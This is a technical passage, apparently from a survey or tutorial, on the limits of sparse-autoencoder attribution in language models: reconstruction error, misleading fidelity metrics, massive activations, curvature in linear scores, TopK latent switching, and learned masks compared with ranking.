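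Ruling out a cause is harder still. The lack of a high-scoring gender latent doesn't show that gender played almost no part in a decision. A thousand latents that each contribute 0.002 add up to 2, though none would pass a threshold of 0.01, and the reconstruction error may contain information about gender that no latent represents.

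## What the reconstruction leaves out

An attribution over latents can't rule out a cause that no latent represents. How serious this is depends on how much of the activation the SAE misses and on whether the model uses the missing part.

### Why the usual measures can flatter

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the average squared error by the variance of the activations:

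$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the reconstruction error and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation. An SAE with an FVU of 0.1 explains 90% of the variance.

Researchers also measure substitution fidelity directly, usually by how much the next-token loss rises. Many papers convert this rise into "loss recovered". If $L_M$ is the original model's loss, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_{\mathrm{abl}}$ the loss with the activation ablated, then

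$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{abl}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{abl}} - L_M}$$

Each of these measures can make an SAE look better than it is. Explained variance depends on what the error is divided by. *Llama Scope* (2024), which released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, divides the error by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean. Suppose the mean activation has a squared length of 9 and the activations vary around it with a variance of 1. An SAE that always outputs the mean gives no information about individual inputs, but its explained variance by this formula is 1 − 1/10 = 90%.

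The rise in loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If both models give "are" a 60% probability, but the original model gives most of the rest to "were" and the reconstructed model gives it to "banana", their losses are the same whenever "are" is correct. The KL divergence would show the difference because it compares the probabilities of all tokens.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that the model predicts text better with reconstructions than with the original activations, so the loss recovered is above 1. For each token, its method uses gradients to find the layer most relevant to the prediction and inserts the reconstruction only at that layer. Better predictions may be useful, but for attribution, a fall in loss is as much a departure from the original model as a rise.

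Almost any reconstruction would also score well on loss recovered, because the metric's baseline is a model with its whole residual stream ablated, which does little better than guessing. If the loss is 2.0 originally, 12 after ablation and 2.2 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered is 98%.

### Loss as training compute

A rise of 0.2 sounds small, but improvements in loss are expensive. The loss of a language model falls with its training compute $C$ roughly as $L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}$, where $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Solving for compute shows how much would have been enough to train a model as good as the reconstructed one, as a fraction of the original:

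$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{C_M} = \left(\frac{L_M - E}{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - E}\right)^{1/a}$$

With $E = 1.7$ and $a = 0.15$, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 gives a compute ratio of $(0.3/0.5)^{6.67}$, or about 3%. The SAE that recovered 98% of the loss therefore lowers the model's performance to that of a model trained with about 3% of the compute. For a weaker model with a loss of 4.0, the same 0.2 rise would give a ratio of about 57%.

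According to a 2024 argument based on this conversion, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model no better than one with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its compute. The best case cited was OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, which left the model equivalent to one with about a tenth of the compute. These estimates were for a single SAE. The circuits of Marks and colleagues use SAEs at several places in every layer, so dropping all the errors at once could do more damage.

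The conversion is rough because researchers rarely know the right curve for a particular model. If $E$ were 1.5 instead of 1.7, the 3% above would become 11%. Losing 97% of the compute doesn't mean that the SAE missed 97% of the model's features. Still, a high percentage of loss recovered is compatible with a large loss of ability.

### Massive activations

FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so a single dominant direction can determine the score. Many language models have such a direction because a few coordinates take very large values at a few tokens, often including the first. These massive activations help produce attention sinks, tokens that attention heads attend to by default.

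Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten models and found that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If $w$ is that direction's share, the FVU splits into

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. If $w$ is 0.99 and the SAE misses 30% of the remaining variance, the total FVU is about 0.003, and a paper would report that the SAE explains 99.7% of the variance. In the most extreme real case, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

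Attribution usually depends on activations other than the massive ones. Massive activations can be nearly the same whatever the input, so they are unlikely to distinguish "The parents" from "The parent". An SAE could reconstruct the massive activations perfectly and still miss whether the subject is singular or plural.

Most of the released SAEs that Delisle and Tan checked were barely affected. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total FVU. For Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the total, and for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, it was almost 100 times the total, the largest discrepancy. However, *Qwen-Scope* removed activations of extreme length before training. When Delisle and Tan did the same, which excluded about 0.8% of activations in the layers they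 tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03. An explained-variance figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a few extreme tokens were handled.

Massive activations can also mislead a search for important latents. An SAE may build the dominant direction from several latents whose other components cancel. For example,

$$(10, 0) = 5 \cdot (1,\ 0.2) + 5 \cdot (1,\ {-0.2})$$

Ablating the first latent leaves $(5, -1)$. The −1 was not in the original activation, and it may disrupt later layers even though neither latent represents anything along that axis. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss from ablating the whole latent, which fits the idea that ablation raises the loss by breaking the cancellation.

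They also tested the effect on the choice between "is" and "are". They picked five of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects and tried to switch the model's preference by setting these latents to their values from a sentence with a different subject. An attempt counted as a success only if the preference did not also switch when a noun other than the subject changed. Excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2, and from 0% to 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The rate stayed at about 64% in Gemma-2-2B, whose dominant direction holds less of the variance.

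### Sparsity, width and layer

Allowing more active latents usually reduces the error, but explained variance may hardly reflect the improvement. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token. Doubling the number barely changed explained variance but generally reduced the rise in loss. The extra latents apparently captured small parts of the activation that mattered for prediction.

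Fidelity also depended on where in the model the SAE was applied. In Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions of the residual stream and of MLP outputs preserved the model's predictions better than reconstructions of attention outputs. The first two layers were easy to reconstruct, the next few were much harder, and later layers gradually became easier again.

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced Llama-3-8B's residual stream with its reconstruction, one layer at a time. The table shows the change in loss, how often the reconstructed and original models agreed on the most likely next token, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

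| Layer | Change in loss (bits per token) | Same top token (%) | HellaSwag accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 0 | 100 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 30.6 |
| 16 | 5.4 | 18.1 | 40.3 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 36.2 | 44.1 |
| 24 | 2.6 | 46.6 | 54.1 |
| 28 | 2.6 | 49.6 | 56.2 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 67.0 | 58.2 |

These results are probably worse than the SAEs would achieve in normal use. Their developers designed them for 192 active latents per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 so that all the models in their study would have the same number.

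The reconstructions in early layers did worse partly because later layers amplified their errors. The errors were also more harmful to begin with, since the two models already differed visibly one or two layers later. The same method found much less variation between layers in GPT-2 Small, so early layers are not always hard to reconstruct.

Adding more latents to the SAE also reduces the error, but probably not to zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work at OpenAI in which the best-fitting curve for error against the number of latents included a constant, so on that curve even an infinitely wide SAE would leave some error. A similar curve for GPT-4, with training compute in place of width, levelled off at about 9% of the variance.

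### Is the error harmless noise?

SAE reconstruction errors can change a model's predictions more than random noise of the same size, which later layers might ignore. In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream either with their SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, and Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological.

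Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random direction doesn't follow this pattern, so much of the change may lie along directions to which the model is not very sensitive. They instead took the difference between two activations from other texts and rescaled it to the size of the SAE error. These changes generally had effects closer to those of the SAE errors. The match varied by layer and was almost exact in layer 6.

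With the better comparison, the errors' effect is no longer puzzling, but the errors still matter. The comparison suggests that an SAE error disturbs the model about as much as a real difference in content of the same size.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions resemble real activations. The experiment moved one activation towards another in small steps and recorded when the model's response changed fastest. On average, this happened at step 41.1 on the way to a real activation, 41.5 on the way to its reconstruction and 52.5 on the way to a random one. The small delay for reconstructions suggests they lose some information. These averages don't show whether the loss matters for a particular answer.

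### What the error contains

Some of the error could consist of features for which the SAE has no latent. Suppose an activation is $a\,\mathbf{u} + b\,\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the SAE has a latent only for $\mathbf{u}$. The error is then

$$b\,\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$$

which is a linear function of the activation. Now suppose the SAE does have a latent for $\mathbf{v}$, but sets it to zero whenever $b$ is below 0.5. The error is $b\,\mathbf{v}$ for weak activations and zero for strong ones, and no linear function reproduces this. An error that is linearly predictable from the activation is therefore more likely to come from features the SAE has not learned.

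Engels and colleagues tested how predictable SAE reconstruction errors were in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from activation to error on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half overall. The size of the error was even more predictable. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, which would be surprising if the errors were random.

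In the middle layers, widening the SAEs while keeping the same number of active latents reduced the linearly predictable part of the error, but the nonlinear part stayed about constant. This could explain why the error seems to level off as SAEs grow. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error. Choosing the latents with a slower search instead of the trained encoder barely reduced it, so the encoder's choices are probably not the main cause of this error.

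Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, but these still missed 54% of the variance in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. The latents for the nonlinear part were also slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest, so the split probably doesn't cleanly separate missing features from other errors. Each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so neither is safe to ignore.

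### What error nodes do in a circuit

The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used missed only 1% to 15% of the variance, but the model's performance collapsed when they removed the residual stream's error nodes from their circuits. Removing the error nodes of attention and MLP outputs did much less harm. This difference makes sense because everything one layer passes to the next goes through the residual stream, so its error nodes can carry information from all earlier layers.

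A follow-up on Gemma-2-2B looked at what these error nodes contribute in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". The researchers first found that a circuit's average faithfulness could be misleading, because when the full model gives the two verb forms nearly equal probabilities, the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero and the score can be huge. Keeping only sentences on which the model was confident lowered the score of one circuit with about 1,000 units from 0.83 to 0.53.

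On these sentences, they replaced the residual-stream error nodes at the last token with their averages in every layer but the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. When they then restored about 25 important latents in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values, faithfulness recovered to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the damage therefore came from the effect on these later latents, which the model needed information in the earlier errors to compute.

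One possible reason is that the model works out over several layers whether the subject is singular or plural. A single-layer SAE may have no latent for the unfinished result, which then ends up in the error until a later SAE has a latent for it. Another possible reason is that the errors contain complete features that one SAE after another failed to learn. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The recovery was also incomplete, so some information probably reached the output without passing through the restored latents.

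The errors must contain information about the subject, because replacing them with those from a sentence whose subject had the other number pushed the model towards the other verb form. Some of the damage from removing the errors may come from unnatural activations, which later layers handle badly, but this alone wouldn't explain why the replacement moved the answer in that direction.

Error nodes also had a larger joint effect than their individual effects suggested. Ablating the errors of a few neighbouring early layers did little, while ablating those of layers 11 to 18 together cut faithfulness to about 0.3. An attribution that scores each node separately could give all these error nodes low scores and leave them out of the circuit, even though the model depends on them as a group.

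### Keeping or dropping the error node

An explanation that includes the error nodes accounts for everything the model does, but parts of it can't be interpreted. In the Gemma-2-2B example, the diagram would show an interpretable latent for plural subjects supporting the plural verb. But that latent would depend on a series of error nodes, so the diagram wouldn't explain how the model found the right noun.

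Dropping the error nodes leaves a diagram of only latents, but this diagram describes a model in which the reconstruction replaces the activation. That model may barely be able to do the task.

Reporting circuit faithfulness with and without the error nodes would at least show how much of the behaviour depends on what the latents fail to reconstruct. Suppose two circuits both score 0.9 with their error nodes, but without them one scores 0.8 and the other 0.1. Latents explain most of the behaviour in the first circuit, but the second depends mostly on error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

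Part of an SAE's error may be predictable from other parts of the model. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of one SAE's error from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into that layer. Such predictions might replace part of an error node with connections to earlier latents, but most of the node would still be unexplained.

The part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out matters less for choosing which latents to test than for ruling out a cause. Attribution to neurons has no such remainder, because the contributions of all the neurons in an MLP block add up exactly to its output, apart from any bias.

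### When conclusions carry over

Anyone who drops the errors needs to know which conclusions about the reconstructed model also hold for the original. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer a certificate for one such conclusion, about average next-token loss. They first run the SAE on a set of calibration texts and collect every latent that becomes active. Then they build a reconstructed model that uses only the latents in this pool. If $R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss on new text and $R(\hat{M})$ is that of the reconstructed model, then

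$$R(M) \leq R(\hat{M}) + \varepsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full SAE, $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. To keep $\Delta$ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average each model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They estimate the other quantities from test texts and add a margin for sampling error. The margin shrinks as the number of texts grows.

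The guarantee holds only if the model, SAE and pool are fixed before testing, and the test texts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the text the guarantee is meant to cover. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if its bound is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits per token for Llama-3-8B.

By this standard, the certificate succeeded at the one layer used in the main tests of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. In Llama-3-8B it succeeded at four of the eight layers in the table: 20, 24, 28 and 30. At the other four, it would have failed with any number of test texts. The certificates still held when random tokens replaced 15% of the text, but not when all the tokens were random.

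The standard is lenient because its bound counts the loss added by reconstruction roughly twice, once in the reconstructed model's loss and again in $\varepsilon$. Llama-3-8B's loss is 5.29 bits, so a reconstruction that adds as much as 5.8 bits per token could still pass if the pool covered every latent it needed. Layer 20 passed even though the reconstructed model agreed with the original on the top token only 36% of the time. The test can therefore give strong evidence that a reconstruction is poor, but only weak evidence that it is good.

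The certificate also doesn't cover the conclusions people usually draw from an attribution. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to average predictive behaviour and exclude the meaning and causal role of individual latents.

A simple bound is more useful for attribution. Suppose the output measure differs between the original and reconstructed models by at most $\delta$ on the prompts of interest, both before and after ablating a latent. The latent's effect in the original model is then within $2\delta$ of its effect in the reconstructed one. If $\delta$ is 0.3 and ablation lowers the measure by 2 in the reconstructed model, it lowers it by between 1.4 and 2.6 in the original. If ablation lowers the measure by only 0.5 in the reconstructed model, the original effect could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1, so even its sign is uncertain. Researchers have to check the difference between the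 models after the ablation as well as before, because models that agree before an ablation may respond to it differently.

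## When a first-order score mispredicts an intervention

Attribution scores would be inexact even with a perfect reconstruction, because they are linear estimates and the model's response is usually nonlinear. This distorts scores for both neurons and latents. Scores for latents can also be wrong because intervening on one SAE's latents can switch latents in the next SAE on or off, and a gradient measured before the intervention doesn't account for this.

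### Curvature in the model

If an intervention moves the activation by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, its true effect on the output measure is

$$m(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) - m(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{g} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \mathbf{H}\,\boldsymbol{\delta} + R$$

where the Hessian $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only $\mathbf{g} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), the quadratic term accounts for most of the resulting error and the remainder $R$ is smaller.

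Suppose the measure depends on one latent's activation as $m(z) = z + z^2/4$, and the activation is 2. The slope at that point is 2, so the estimated drop from zeroing the latent is 4, but the real drop is 3. For halving the latent, the estimate is 2 and the real drop is 1.75. Making the intervention half as large cuts the error to a quarter, from 1 to 0.25. Linear scores are therefore most reliable for small changes, and ablation often changes the activation by a large amount.

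A single Hessian-vector product, an operation similar to a backward pass, gives the quadratic term for one intervention. But each latent has its own $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, so correcting thousands of scores exactly would take thousands of these products. Ablating each latent and measuring the effect would be no slower.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested linear scores for latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used one SAE per model and kept its reconstruction error in place. Because no later SAE was involved, any mismatch between the score and the measured effect came from curvature in the model. When they ablated single latents, the score correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Predictions based on how a latent's activation varied with the output across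 prompts were right in only 17% to 35% of cases, counting a prediction of zero as wrong.

They also steered the models along the latents' decoder directions. For very small steps, the scores matched the measured effects almost perfectly. When the step was as large as the latent's highest activation, the score was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of one set of latents, depending on the model. At five times that step, the share was 65% to 74%.

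These steering results probably understate how much curvature affects ablations. Guo and colleagues steered in both directions and averaged the two slopes, which cancels the quadratic term. In the example above, moving the latent from 2 to 3 raises the measure by 2.25, and moving it from 2 to 1 lowers it by 1.75. The average is 2, which equals the slope at the starting point, though that slope mispredicts each move by 0.25. An ablation moves the latent in only one direction, so the quadratic term does not cancel.

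A few units may cause most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four of GPT-2's components accounted for 80% of the total error in one test. If latents behave similarly, measuring a few effects directly would remove most of the error. But ablating only the units with the highest scores might miss the worst cases, because a unit whose effect has flattened out can have a score near zero.

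### Latents that switch on and off

Curvature is the only source of error when we estimate a latent's effect on the output directly. Tracing the latent's effect on latents in a later SAE adds a second source, because that SAE's activation rule may select different latents after the intervention.

Suppose a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ has two latents with encoder values of 1.00 and 0.98. Only the first is active, so the activations are $(1.00, 0)$. If an intervention in an earlier layer lowers the first encoder value by 0.05, the linear prediction keeps the first latent active and gives $(0.95, 0)$. But the second latent now has the larger encoder value, so it replaces the first, and the actual activations are $(0, 0.98)$.

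In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li measured how often changing a latent in one layer's SAE changes which latents are active in the next layer's SAE. He tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Zeroing one latent changed the active set in 74% to 89% of cases, and reducing it by only 10% did so in 19% to 25%. When zeroing a latent changed the active set, the latents that had switched on or off made up 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

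The activation rule makes a large difference. Under ReLU, a latent's activation shrinks gradually to zero, so crossing zero changes little. In a ReLU pair that Li tested, zeroing one latent pushed some later latent across zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A JumpReLU latent drops straight from its threshold to zero, so it can cause the same kind of jump as TopK.

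ReLU's smoothness doesn't make it the better choice overall. The ReLU SAEs had about 87 active latents per token, against 16 for TopK SAEs on the same model and layers, and still left more of the variance unexplained (17% and 22% at the two layers, against 13% and 16%). Their training also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of ReLU and TopK.

Neurons in most current dense models have no cutoff like the SAE's, because their nonlinearity is smooth. MoE models are a partial exception, because the router can switch abruptly from one expert to another. Unlike the SAE's cutoff, which comes only from the tool used to describe the model, that switch is part of the model's own computation.

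### Selecting again

A latent's margin is how far its encoder value is from the point where the SAE would switch it on or off. If $p_j$ is the encoder value of latent $j$ and $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th largest encoder value, the margin in a TopK SAE is

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1},\, 0) & \text{if latent } j \text{ is active} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k,\, 0) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

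The margin of a ReLU latent is its encoder value, and the margin of a JumpReLU latent is its encoder value minus the threshold. In the example, the margins are 0.02 and −0.02, both smaller in size than the change of 0.05.

As a correction, Li proposes adding the predicted change to every latent's encoder value, including those of inactive latents, and then applying the TopK rule again. In the example, the predicted encoder values are 0.95 and 0.98, and choosing the larger gives the right answer, $(0, 0.98)$. The cutoff has to be recomputed from the new encoder values because neither latent would pass the old cutoff of 1.00.

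The corrected prediction is exact when the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention, because the predicted encoder values are then correct, and applying the activation rule to them gives the correct latent activations. Any error that remains after selecting the active latents again must therefore come from nonlinearity in that part of the model.

Li divides the size of the prediction error by the size of the true change in activations, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. When one latent in a Pythia-70M pair was zeroed, selecting again reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. On the ReLU pair, the ordinary linear prediction had an error of only 0.075. The table separates the two sources of error in the Pythia-70M pair and pools interventions that zeroed a latent, halved it or reduced it by 10%.

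| Prediction of the encoder values | Error with original active latents | Error after selecting again |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.564 | 0.033 |
| Linear, with attention weights recomputed exactly | 0.552 | 0.024 |

Recomputing the attention weights removes some of the curvature error, but barely helps if the prediction keeps the original latents active. Using integrated gradients and then reselecting the active latents reduced the error to about 0.00003, with five gradient evaluations per intervention. So in this pair, most of the error came from ignoring changes in which latents were active, and nearly all the rest came from curvature.

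The correction works less well when an intervention removes many latents at once, because larger changes involve more curvature. In the same pair, zeroing all 16 active latents gave an error of 0.670 with reselection and 0.631 without it.

Margins also help identify which predictions to trust. Li estimated a bound on each prediction's error, using derivatives from before, midway through and after the intervention, and accepted a predicted on-or-off state only if the latent's margin exceeded this bound. None of the roughly 668 million accepted states was wrong. The rule accepted 59% to 87% of all states, but most of these belonged to latents that were off and stayed off. It accepted 32% to 57% of the states predicted to be on.

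For a small number of interventions, rerunning the model is simpler and gives the exact answer. On a data-centre GPU, recomputing 48 interventions at one token took about 3 milliseconds, while building and using the corrected graph took about 10.

### Better latents, worse output

Contrary to expectation, Li found that predicting later latents more accurately made predictions of the output worse. The test used 200 sentence openings, such as "The author near the cabinets", in which a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and its verb. Li changed one latent at a time at the last token, predicted the activations of the next SAE, and put these predictions back into the model together with the reconstruction error from before the intervention. The table shows the average distance between the resulting change in the logit difference and the change the intervention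 actually caused, over the 4,893 interventions that had a noticeable effect.

| Activations put back into the model | Mean error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Linear prediction, original active latents | 0.146 |
| The same, plus random extra latents | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Linear prediction after selecting again | 0.285 |

Selecting again nearly doubled the error and did worse than predicting no change. Results were poor even with the true activations, so inaccurate predictions of the latents can't be the main problem.

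The problem is that the reconstruction error changes too. In the TopK example, suppose the activation is $(1.00, 0.98)$ and each latent reads and writes one coordinate. Only the first latent is active, so the second coordinate is entirely reconstruction error. Let the gradient of the output measure be $(2, -1)$, as in the earlier example.

| Case | Reconstruction | Error | Activation | Effect on output |
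|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | (1.00, 0) | (0, 0.98) | (1.00, 0.98) | |
| After the intervention | (0, 0.98) | (0.95, 0) | (0.95, 0.98) | −0.10 |
| Linear prediction, old error | (0.95, 0) | (0, 0.98) | (0.95, 0.98) | −0.10 |
| Correct latents, old error | (0, 0.98) | (0, 0.98) | (0, 1.96) | −2.98 |

The linear prediction gets the output right even though it gets both latents wrong. Combining the correct latents with the old error gives an effect about 30 times too large, because the second coordinate now appears in both the reconstruction and the old error, while the first appears in neither. The model's activation moves by only 0.05, but the reconstruction moves by 1.40. The actual error also changes, in nearly the opposite direction, and cancels most of the reconstruction's movement.

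A first-order score mispredicts an intervention whenever one latent replaces another near the cutoff. The reconstruction then changes by roughly the cutoff times the distance between the two decoder directions, however small the intervention is. In the five public TopK pairs, the latents that switched on or off typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's whole activation change. When Li updated the reconstruction error along with the true activations, the model necessarily reproduced the intervention's effect exactly.

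An attribution that treats the error node as a constant is most accurate when it also keeps the set of active latents fixed, because updating only the latents makes them inconsistent with the error node. Selecting the active latents again is useful for predicting which later latents an intervention will switch on, but the intervention's effect on the output should be estimated from the change in the model's activation itself.

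The difference grows over several layers. Li predicted latents two layers later by passing the change through the SAE in between. This gave an error of 0.884 with the original active latents and 0.999 after reselecting the active latents. Following the change through the residual stream and using an SAE only at the end reduced the error to 0.053.

The reversal on the output comes from one pair of SAEs in a small model, on one grammatical task, so its size may differ in other settings. But the cancellation follows from how TopK SAEs work. It doesn't occur with neurons because they leave no reconstruction error to update.

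### Ranking latents or learning a mask

Exact scores can produce a bad circuit when units are redundant, as in the earlier example, or when they depend on one another. Suppose an early latent, A1, affects the output only through a later latent, A2, and this route contributes 2. Another early latent, B1, acts only through three later latents that contribute 0.9 each. Ablating B1 removes 2.7, while ablating A1 or A2 removes 2. If a circuit may contain only two latents, ranking by score selects B1 and either A1 or A2. This circuit contributes nothing because it leaves out all three latents that B1 acts through and one of the two latents on the A route. Choosing A1 and A2 would have kept 2 of the total 4.7.

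The alternative is to choose the latents together by learning a mask. Each latent gets a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with the latent's activation set to

$$f_i^0 + s_i\,(f_i - f_i^0)$$

so 1 keeps the latent and 0 ablates it. Training adjusts all these numbers to match the full model's output while a penalty pushes them towards zero. It gradually forces each one to become either 0 or 1.

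*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, compares learned masks with ranking by integrated gradients. It uses only four SAEs, placed in the residual stream about ten layers apart, and includes no error nodes. One learned circuit kept 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 latents.

How much the learned mask helped depended on the task. One task was to predict what Python prints when a program looks up a name in a dictionary, which is an error message if the name isn't a key. Ranking never recovered more than half of the model's performance on this task, and the mask did much better. On subject-verb agreement, the mask did only slightly better than ranking. Both methods needed many latents to track which person a sentence refers to, because each name needs its own latent in every SAE.

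The report suggests that ranking picks "orphaned" latents, like B1 in the example above, whose effects can't pass through the rest of the circuit. This is plausible but untested outside a toy model. Mask training also runs the model with latents ablated, so it accounts for curvature and for later latents switching on or off. Any of these differences could explain mask training's advantage over ranking. The report proposes scoring the latents again inside a finished circuit, where orphaned latents should have no effect.

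The comparison also favours the mask because the mask is trained to optimise almost the same quantity that the faithfulness test measures. A mask could choose latents that reproduce the answer but that the full model doesn't use. On circuit completeness, which tests for this, both methods scored close to the ideal of zero, and ranking was sometimes slightly better. So the mask's latents do matter to the model, but the mask has a clear advantage over ranking only in faithfulness.

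The small circuit for the dictionary task also led to a successful prediction. It relied on latents that detect repeated words, which suggested that the model might mistake any repeated name for a valid key. The researchers therefore wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value instead of a key. Looking up that name should produce an error, but the model assigned 66% probability to a number and only 8% to the start of an error message.

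A circuit of 20 latents is easier to read than one of 1,000, but with only four SAEs it leaves out most of the computation. It describes what information is present at four points, but not how the layers between them produce it. Its size is therefore not comparable with that of a circuit with SAEs or neurons at every layer.

Faithfulness can also be a poor guide to which circuit is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits made of connections between model components or, for one task, whole attention heads. Among circuits found by four methods in pretrained language models, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They attribute this partly to the ablation of signals outside the circuit. Restoring some of the original signals there reversed 96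 of 100 selected mistakes.

These mistakes were usually small. When the ablation used values from other prompts, the chosen circuit matched the model's answers about 1 to 2 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit in the pair. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the score compares whole probability distributions and the test checks only the final answer. But with zero ablation, when the score favoured the wrong learned mask in a pair, that mask matched the model's answers almost 12 points less often on average. Training a mask to maximise faithfulness could lead to the same kind of mistake.

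The same experiments cast doubt on whether learned masks are better in general. The table shows how often circuits of equal size gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, for the year task, a correct answer.

| Task | Ranking by integrated gradients (%) | Learned mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 98.1 | 85.6 |
| Completing a later year | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Completing a Python docstring | 34.5 | 37.2 |
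| Completing an acronym | 83.0 | 33.1 |

Geng and colleagues limited mask training to 300 updates, so longer training might have helped. Still, ranking beat the mask by a wide margin on two tasks and lost narrowly on the other two. The advantage in Gemma 9B may therefore depend on using latents, on the tasks or on how the mask was trained.

A reader of the Gemma 9B report raised a similar objection, asking whether the result would hold for neurons. Earlier work had tried almost the same masking technique on other parts of a model without finding such a clear advantage. The researchers replied that they wanted to run the comparison with neurons but had not done so. They said their set-up would require "neurons of the residual stream", which are coordinates, not the neurons inside MLP blocks.

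The small size of the Gemma 9B circuits is weak evidence for latents over neurons until someone compares the two using the same selection method, layers and ablation. Arora and colleagues built their neuron circuits from the units with the highest attribution scores, so a learned mask might find smaller neuron circuits too.

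## How the choice of dictionary changes the explanation

The size and content of a latent circuit also depend on which SAE supplies the latents. A trained model's neurons are fixed, but the latents vary with the SAE's width (the number of latents), sparsity, training data and random seed. Two SAEs can reconstruct a layer equally well and still give different explanations of the same behaviour. The choice of SAE can therefore make an explanation wrong, as can reconstruction error and the linear estimate.

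### Splitting

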